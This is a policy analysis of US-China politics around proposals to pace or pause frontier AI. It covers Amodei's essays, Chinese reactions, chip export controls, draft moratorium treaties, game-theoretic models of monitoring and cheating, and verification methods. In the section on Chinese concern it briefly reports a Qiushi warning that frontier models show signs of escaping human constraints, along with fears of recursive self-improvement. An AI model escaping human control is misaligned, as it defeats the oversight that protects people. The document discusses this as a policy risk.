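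The finance blog Gongfu Caijing's *Three Giants Slam on the Brakes* (2026) summed up the offer as "I can slow down, but first you must fall far behind me." It also treated the danger as serious, and described the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody trusts the others enough to stop. It drew a lesson from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not stop the number of nuclear-armed states from rising from five to nine, and concluded that people who impose limits always intend them for others.

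### American critics feared a gift to China

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins." According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said two days later that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Johnson thought that AI companies could regulate themselves.

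American and Chinese critics were imagining different policies, and each could be right about the one they feared. Johnson was thinking of a halt that applied only to Americans, as in the second and third rows of the table, where China catches up or overtakes the United States, while the Global Times was thinking of the last row, where China falls further behind.

Amodei wrote the lead limit to answer the American objection. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. Anything he added to reassure Washington, such as tighter controls or a promise to keep the lead, gave Beijing another reason to be suspicious. Kennedy had a similar problem with the 1963 test ban, which had to satisfy both the Senate and Moscow.

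Other Americans questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down by themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. His complaint is close to Xiao's even though he was not speaking for a rival state, so people can suspect a market leader of wanting to lock in its advantage without any hostility between countries.

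The experts in Qi's article see no real conflict between Amodei and the officials who opposed him, since both want to contain China. Both do want America to stay ahead, but they disagree over whether American companies should slow down. That disagreement matters a great deal to China, because an American slowdown would help it catch up. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert whom Qi quotes, predicts that no company will slow down. If he is right, Beijing would face the controls without any American restraint.

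Some advocates of pacing think the United States could safely slow down first. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies draw on American models, which would be less capable. If so, the second row of the table is wrong, because China's speed would fall along with America's.

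The argument that China slows down whenever America does counters the fear that an American slowdown would benefit China, but it also makes the slowdown less useful as a signal. If Beijing accepts the argument, it will conclude that Washington is giving up very little of its lead. The slowdown would look like a real sacrifice if Beijing instead believed that Chinese developers could keep going unaided.

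### The September summit and after

Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on a state visit in late September, with AI governance among the expected topics. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

A hotline is easier to accept than a slowdown because it does not limit what either side can build. It cannot preserve a lead, so the country that is behind cannot reasonably refuse it for that reason. But because a hotline sets no limits, agreeing to one shows little about whether either government would accept them. It could still make later talks easier if reports from the other side convinced each government that the dangers were real.

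Amodei's second essay dealt mainly with American law. It proposed compulsory audits, outside evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It restated the third step of his plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". After two months of Chinese criticism, he still supported the controls and offered nothing in exchange for them.

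In the same essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. He continued to warn against an American delay that China did not match.

Such a freeze makes more sense for China if it expects the chip controls to hold its companies back. American officials who say the controls are working therefore unintentionally give Beijing a reason to accept a freeze, while Chinese commentators who say the controls have failed give it a reason to refuse.

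### Why chip controls weigh so heavily

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and American export controls restrict China's access to the best ones. Chinese suspicion of these controls is older than any proposal to slow frontier AI. The Biden administration introduced them as part of a containment strategy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One motive was the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would gain irreversible dominance.

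Anthropic has been among the strongest supporters of the controls. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that were majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

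In May 2026 Anthropic described its aim in the terms a suspicious rival would use. It wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of one to two years if they stopped smuggling and distillation, and that the opportunity might not last long.

A lead of 12 to 24 months is also about what American companies would need to take the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety research. Anthropic may therefore want the lead partly so that these companies can slow down without being overtaken. But it already wanted the lead in May, four months before Amodei proposed a slowdown, and it gave other reasons, such as spreading the democracies' AI around the world. A Chinese reader who had seen the May paper could reasonably conclude that the lead was an aim in itself.

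This record makes the reassuring parts of the September essay less persuasive. By Bayes' rule, asking for chip controls is not evidence of sincerity, because an opportunist who only wanted to hold China back would be at least as likely to ask for them as a sincere proposer. The controls would also cost Anthropic little, since it sells access to models and American chipmakers would lose the sales.

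Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summarized Beijing's question for the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help on safety while cutting off its supply of computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She also said that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

The future of the controls was unsettled at the end of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls robustly, and calls a middle path more likely. Chinese officials therefore cannot assume that Washington will follow Amodei's advice. They also cannot count on the controls being relaxed, so they have reason to build up their own chip supply whatever they think about safety.

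A very large American lead could itself be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Amodei wants a longer lead so that developers have time to be careful, but Chinese leaders could see it as a sign that they have less and less time to act.

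### Chinese concern about AI, and other grounds for doubt

Chinese officials do worry about dangerous AI. Shortly before the September dispute, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This warning is close to Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement, and Qiushi is a far more authoritative outlet than the Global Times.

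The Qiushi essay makes it harder to explain Chinese resistance as simple indifference to the danger. A government can believe that AI may escape control and still reject a particular plan to slow it, especially one written by a rival's companies.

Other explanations for China's scepticism are unrelated to the American lead. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in Singapore's Straits Times, points to confidence that the state could stop a rogue AI system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting the people responsible. Officials who believe this would see less need for a slowdown, even on equal terms. The Qiushi warning suggests that not everyone in the party shares that confidence.

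The same report suggests a cultural difference: Chinese people tend to see AI as part of nature, while Westerners imagine an apocalypse. This explanation is harder to test and accounts for less. Chinese culture did not change between September and November, when a party journal raised the possibility of human extinction, and many Americans are also sceptical of such warnings.

China's approach to AI also gives it less reason to want a slowdown. Hu argues that American companies have concentrated on building the most powerful models, while China has spread cheaper ones through its factories and businesses. He thinks the Americans are closer to the danger and would gain more from a pause. He acknowledges the danger, and says that nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, keeps it on a separate computer for fear of what it might do.

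These explanations predict different reactions to a better offer. If fear of lock-in is the main obstacle, easing the chip controls or offering equal limits should make China noticeably more willing to negotiate. If confidence in state control is the main obstacle, those concessions would change little, but a serious accident inside China might change a great deal. Nobody has made China such an offer, so the events of 2026 do not show which obstacle matters more. The Bay Area and Israeli experiments suggest that some Chinese readers would also have rated the essay lower just because an American rival wrote it.

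### How Washington reads China's proposals

China has its own plans for governing AI, and American officials have been suspicious of them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Three days later Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organization for cooperation on AI. Xi Jinping has since called for a global governance framework that includes the Global South and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

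An American official could see an advantage for China in each of these ideas. A new organization in which developing countries had a large say might be friendlier to Beijing than to Washington. Support for open-source AI would help Chinese companies, which compete mainly by offering free and inexpensive models. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis in which the bank says the United States still leads in capability, while China competes "aggressively on cost, openness and distribution."

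China's proposals also include little about limiting the most capable models, which worry Amodei most. Guo's call for "open and inclusive development" would let China keep catching up. As with Amodei's plan, the proposer may sincerely believe in the principle and still expect to gain from it.

### How far ahead the United States is

Both sides argue from a lead that nobody measures in a single way.

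| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | How long Chinese models take to match American ones |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | 2.7 per cent | Difference in performance between the top models |
| Hu | 3 to 6 months | A common estimate that he repeats without giving a source |

The first two figures can both be correct, because one measures time and the other measures scores. A gap of 2.7 per cent takes about seven months to close if the best scores rise by 0.4 per cent a month, and three months if they rise by 0.9 per cent. An average over several years also includes older and possibly larger gaps, while the Stanford figure describes the top models at one moment.

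Scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 97 per cent of the questions on a test correctly and another scores 2.7 per cent lower, at about 94.4 per cent, the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes. This would matter little in a chatbot, but an agent that has to complete hundreds of steps without an error would fail far more often. On the other hand, the 2026 index shows that leading American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025, which could not have happened if one side had stayed seven months behind on every task.

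Neither figure measures everything governments care about. Bauschard notes that a country may lead in model performance and trail in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in public institutions. By the estimates he cites, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although sources differ on what counts as a data centre. That lead could let American companies pull ahead quickly if computing power became more important. China might do better if the advantage depended on building drones in large numbers.

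Anthropic and the Global Times agree that the gap is small but explain it differently. Anthropic says China has stayed close by evading export controls and distilling American models. If so, tighter enforcement would widen the gap, as Amodei predicts. Hu says China has stayed close with far less computing power by developing AI in its own way. If he is right, the controls would achieve less and China would probably keep catching up, so it would lose more from a joint slowdown.

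## What an AI moratorium would need to avoid the same reading

If the United States and China slow down equally, China stays behind, so it has a reason to refuse even if it fears the same dangers as the United States. Researchers have published several moratorium designs that would change this, though each would require the United States to give something up or give China a different reason to object.

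### What each design leaves China

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that much to train its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse.

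Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They are right about new models, because both countries would face the same ceiling, which both have already passed. But the draft comes close to freezing each country's position in existing models, because each could keep using the ones it had and neither would have to share them. American companies would keep their stronger models, and Chinese companies could not train new ones large enough to match them.

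Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling", for example through tighter chip controls. If China is seven months behind and throttling would cut its speed to 60 per cent of America's, it would trail by 16.6 months after two years without a deal. Equal pacing would keep the gap at seven months, so China would gain 9.6 months by signing. But if Chinese leaders think the controls will fail and expect to keep catching up, they will expect equal pacing to leave them worse off than no deal.

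The threat also works only if Washington would drop it once China signed, and Amodei has not offered to drop his chip controls in return. Equal pacing would still leave China second, so if the premise is right, the pacing has to be temporary or unequal. If American companies moved at 80 per cent of today's speed and Chinese companies at full speed, China would draw level in 35 months.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a ceiling on training like the one in the draft treaty, but with an expiry date. The limits would last five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them safely. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. China would probably still be behind when the limits ended, but it would not have given up its chance to overtake.

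### Why the time to react shrinks during a pause

Each side is safe in a pause only if it can react in time when the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the time available to react can shrink even if neither country's AI improves. Gan assumes two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader.

1. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to copy as it gets closer. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.
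2. Both countries agree to stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.
3. If the follower secretly restarts research, it has more chips than it had when the pause began. The leader's models have not moved, so the follower catches up sooner.
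4. Inspectors therefore have less time to discover the secret programme, and reaching the same chance of catching it in time costs more.

To price the monitoring, Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A cheat caught in time also ends up with 1.0, because the other side restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when:

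3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This requires a chance of about 32 per cent, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
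| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, the cost of enough monitoring exceeds the gain, and neither country would willingly pay for it. By Gan's account, the AI Futures Project's Plan A has the two countries pausing in 2035 and restarting in 2040. A five-year pause like that would need much cheaper monitoring, or some other way to delay the point where the cost exceeds the gain.

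Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the date is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until at least month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research after it discovers a violation, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first after restarting. If only that stage mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

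Gan's result depends on chips accumulating. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile enough for a rapid breakout. A cap would slow that accumulation, but a country that started with fewer chips would then have trouble getting more.

Giving China more chips would do the most to answer its complaint, but it would also make cheating harder to deter. A follower six months behind the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power. At Gan's original monitoring cost, no agreement with such a follower would work, even at the start. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin, so cheaper monitoring would let Washington concede more.

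### Limiting the level or the rate

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than the number of operations used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Finke points out that a ceiling on operations does not stop progress, because developers would keep finding better data and methods. The ceiling would therefore only slow AI unless the treaty also restricted research, as the draft treaty would.

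The two versions would affect China differently. A ceiling on operations would remove much of the American advantage in chips. If Hu Xijin is right that Chinese companies have kept up with far less computing power by developing their own methods, China would do well under such a ceiling, but a ban on research would take away that strength. China therefore has most reason to like the version with only a ceiling, which Scher and colleagues consider unsafe.

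The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional limit on the rate of AI progress. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. Models could still improve much faster than they do today.

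The leader would normally reach such a threshold first, so the limit could let the laggard close some of the gap before it also had to slow down. But IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and gain "more time and leverage." A Chinese reader would see the same combination in IFP's plan that made Amodei's essay look like a bid for lock-in.

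### What happens to the chip controls

Under the draft treaty, members would normally be free to sell each other AI chips, and the coalition would track every sale. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, while a country that bought a whole supply chain could leave the treaty and keep making chips. China would gain legal access to chips that it cannot buy now, but Washington could still stop it from buying the machines to make its own.

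AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of those China can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. This resembles the naval ratio of 1922. Chinese companies could grow under the policy, but it would put China's second place in writing, as a number.

Analysts disagree about whether AI talks should cover the controls. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) wants to insulate safety talks from the economic contest, so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips. Goldstein and Salib would link the two, using concessions in one to win agreement in the other. Thorbecke's approach suits an exchange of information, which a quarrel over tariffs might otherwise interrupt. It works less well for limits on AI itself. Thorbecke reports that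 a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Washington cannot answer that charge by offering to relax the controls if it refuses to discuss them.

In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. The United States might therefore relax some chip controls in exchange for Chinese action against the theft and unauthorized distillation of American models. China would first have to admit that these were happening, which its commerce ministry has refused to do.

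### Who moves first and who benefits

The leading country can stop first and stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. By Gan's figures, a country six months ahead could stop for almost 12 months before the follower overtook it. But its lead would be gone by then, so a short halt with a fixed end would be safer than an open-ended one.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that avoids the 1946 quarrel between Washington and Moscow by having all countries act together. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would list its large groups of AI chips and move them into declared sites. Before that, governments would take smaller steps to build confidence. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. García Herrero (2026) reported in *The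 seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that the September summit produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, and concluded that neither side intended to slow down.

An agreement could also begin with limits on the leader alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI able to do almost all remote work while the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the United States will use the system to create superintelligence, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Chinese inspectors would do most of the monitoring, because China would have few chips to inspect. Here China asks for the restraint, and Americans would have reason to suspect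 that it wanted time to catch up.

That scenario includes possible compensation for China, such as access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the profits from American growth. The value of an older model depends on how old it is. If China is seven months behind the best American model and the shared model is six months behind, China gains only a month. A share of the profits might be worth more, but China would depend on American companies to keep paying it.

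The draft treaty would give members access to computing facilities for permitted uses, though not to each other's models. Sharing the models would remove the advantage that American companies keep under the present text, but it would also give a rival some of those companies' most valuable property.

### How the pause ends

Finke surveyed eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none set out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover early withdrawal by a member. An AI pause needs conditions for ending on success more than most treaties do, because its members would give up large economic gains while it lasted.

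The draft treaty has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the limits once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and agreed that their methods worked. But the United States and China would both have to consent, so either could prolong the pause because it liked its position, whatever the state of the science. Finke's five-year limit prevents this, but companies might spend the last year preparing to race.

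Each side's position at the restart could matter more than the date. If the two countries' models were equally good when the limits ended but one country had four times as many chips, that country would advance twice as fast on Gan's assumption about research speed, and the other would soon be behind again. A laggard would therefore want chips during the pause as well as the right to resume training afterwards. Finke would raise the ceiling in steps, which would stop the country with more chips from jumping straight to much larger training runs but not from running more experiments.

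Rules on leaving early also affect what a laggard risks by joining. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, and a country that left would also have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage or even bomb its facilities. These terms make breakout harder, but a country that regretted signing would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave.

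### What verification would reveal

The proposed methods differ in how much they would tell a rival beyond whether a country was complying.

| Method | What it would check | What else a rival might learn or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Whether large data centres exist | Little that its spies could not already find |
| Chip registers and site visits | How many chips a country has and where | A list of targets |
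| Review of code and data before training | Whether a run uses permitted methods | A developer's best techniques |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether chips did what their operator said | Little, if the equipment keeps models and data hidden |
| Interviews with researchers | Whether anyone is doing banned research | Which people matter most |
| Remote shut-off switches on chips | Whether an operator can keep using chips without approval | A way to disable a country's AI |

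Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 advanced chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their draft agreement would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept at a declared site, with the register updated every 90 days. They acknowledge that concentrating the chips makes them easier to disable if a country breaks out of the agreement. Soviet officials in 1946 similarly worried that showing foreign inspectors their atomic plants would expose the plants to attack. The exposure would be more even this time, since both countries have data centres and the means to attack the other's.

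A review of training code would expose the United States more, because a laggard can learn more from a leader's methods than the leader can from the laggard's. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they could remember what they read. Inspection would then speed up the spread of ideas that Gan's follower depends on.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes tools meant to avoid that reading by proving one narrow claim at a time, for example that a set of chips is running an existing model and not training a new one, while hiding the model and its data. In one method, a device copies the traffic between chips, and a trusted computer repeats a sample of the work to check whether the results match. Amodo makes such hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It is testing the method on a single rack of chips, which is far smaller than a data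 centre with 100,000 chips. A start-up called Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its own equipment, and will publish the results, including any failures.

If tools like these work, they would raise the chance of catching a cheat without exposing much else, as satellites did for missile talks. But they are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access.

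The draft also requires both Washington and Beijing to consent to any surprise inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, where suspicion would be greatest. The other would still have its own spies and satellites, and would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

### Where the nuclear and naval comparisons break down

In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans tend to cite the nuclear treaties of that period as proof that rivals can cooperate, but a Chinese official may remember that the Soviet Union, the weaker party, no longer exists.

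The comparison with 1922 is also imperfect because governments owned the battleships they agreed to scrap, whereas private companies own most of the leading American models and the chips that run them. Washington would need new laws before it could keep its promises, and it might have to pay compensation. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions would end the limits, regardless of what those conditions were for.

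Nobody can scrap a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more computing operations than the draft treaty would allow, and had openly released many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, and would ban only large-scale retraining. This helps a country that is behind in AI, because it would have at least the models that anyone can download. But countries that never joined the treaty would have them too.

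Naval treaties also left engineers with their knowledge, but a shipyard still needed thousands of tons of steel for every new battleship. Better AI methods reduce the hardware required. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two thirds each year. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If research continued at that pace for two years, the same chips could reach the same level of ability in about 81 days. A fixed limit would soon become too loose, which is why the draft treaty restricts research and lets officials lower the thresholds.

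The lead in AI also changes faster than countries negotiate treaties. The START talks took nine years. China could erase a seven-month American lead, or fall much further behind, before a treaty took effect. A ratio or cut-off date based on today's models might then favour a country other than the one its negotiators had in mind. An equal ceiling carries less of this risk because it does not depend on who was ahead on a particular day.

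The last difference is that frontier AI may endanger the country that builds it. American atomic bombs could not escape their arsenal and act on their own. If the leading country fears its own models, it has a reason to want limits even without a rival, so its proposal is weaker evidence that it seeks an advantage than the American proposal was in 1946.

The same fear can make an agreement harder to enforce. A side is deterred from cheating only if it expects the other to resume racing in response. Gan also tries a version in which an immediate race would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused even if the other side cheated, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At the original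 monitoring cost, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### If one side doubts the danger

All these terms may not matter if a government doesn't believe advanced AI is especially dangerous. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments as low. Chinese officials could say much the same of an American president who wants to win the AI race.

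Better terms can persuade a government with considerable doubts about the danger to accept a pause, but not one that sees no danger at all. Suppose each country expects to gain 5 points by racing and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A country should accept a pause that removes the danger if it thinks racing adds more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that puts the added risk at 10 per cent gains 5 points by pausing. One that puts it at 1 per cent loses 4, so it will refuse. The worried government could give the doubtful one slightly more than 4 points and still be better off. If the doubtful government saw no risk, it would want at least 5 points, which would leave the worried government with nothing to gain.

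Some people who want to race do so because they think the stakes are high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects their view, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that in the race "the free world's very survival will be at stake." A government that believes this has strong reason to fear a pause that its rival might break. A verified joint pause would address that fear, because neither side could win while both were stopped.

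The belief that a rival is racing can also start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American sources built and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. If China is not yet racing, it would give up less by accepting limits now than after it had started.

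The two governments can fear different things and still support a halt. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, so a state could support one without believing that AI will escape human control. In the scenario where China threatens war, China fears American superintelligence because an American government or company would control it. That fear would lead Beijing to negotiate even if it thought the technology itself was safe.

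Rival states can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026) proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. A government that doubts the danger should find this easy to sign, because it does not expect the warning signs to appear. IFP similarly argues that its thresholds might let people who disagree about how fast automated research will go reach a compromise.

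Warning signs may come too late, however. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that governments have to act before anyone trains a model that has one. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require far more intrusive inspection. A threshold low enough to be safe would also interrupt work that the doubtful government considers harmless, so that government would give up more by signing.
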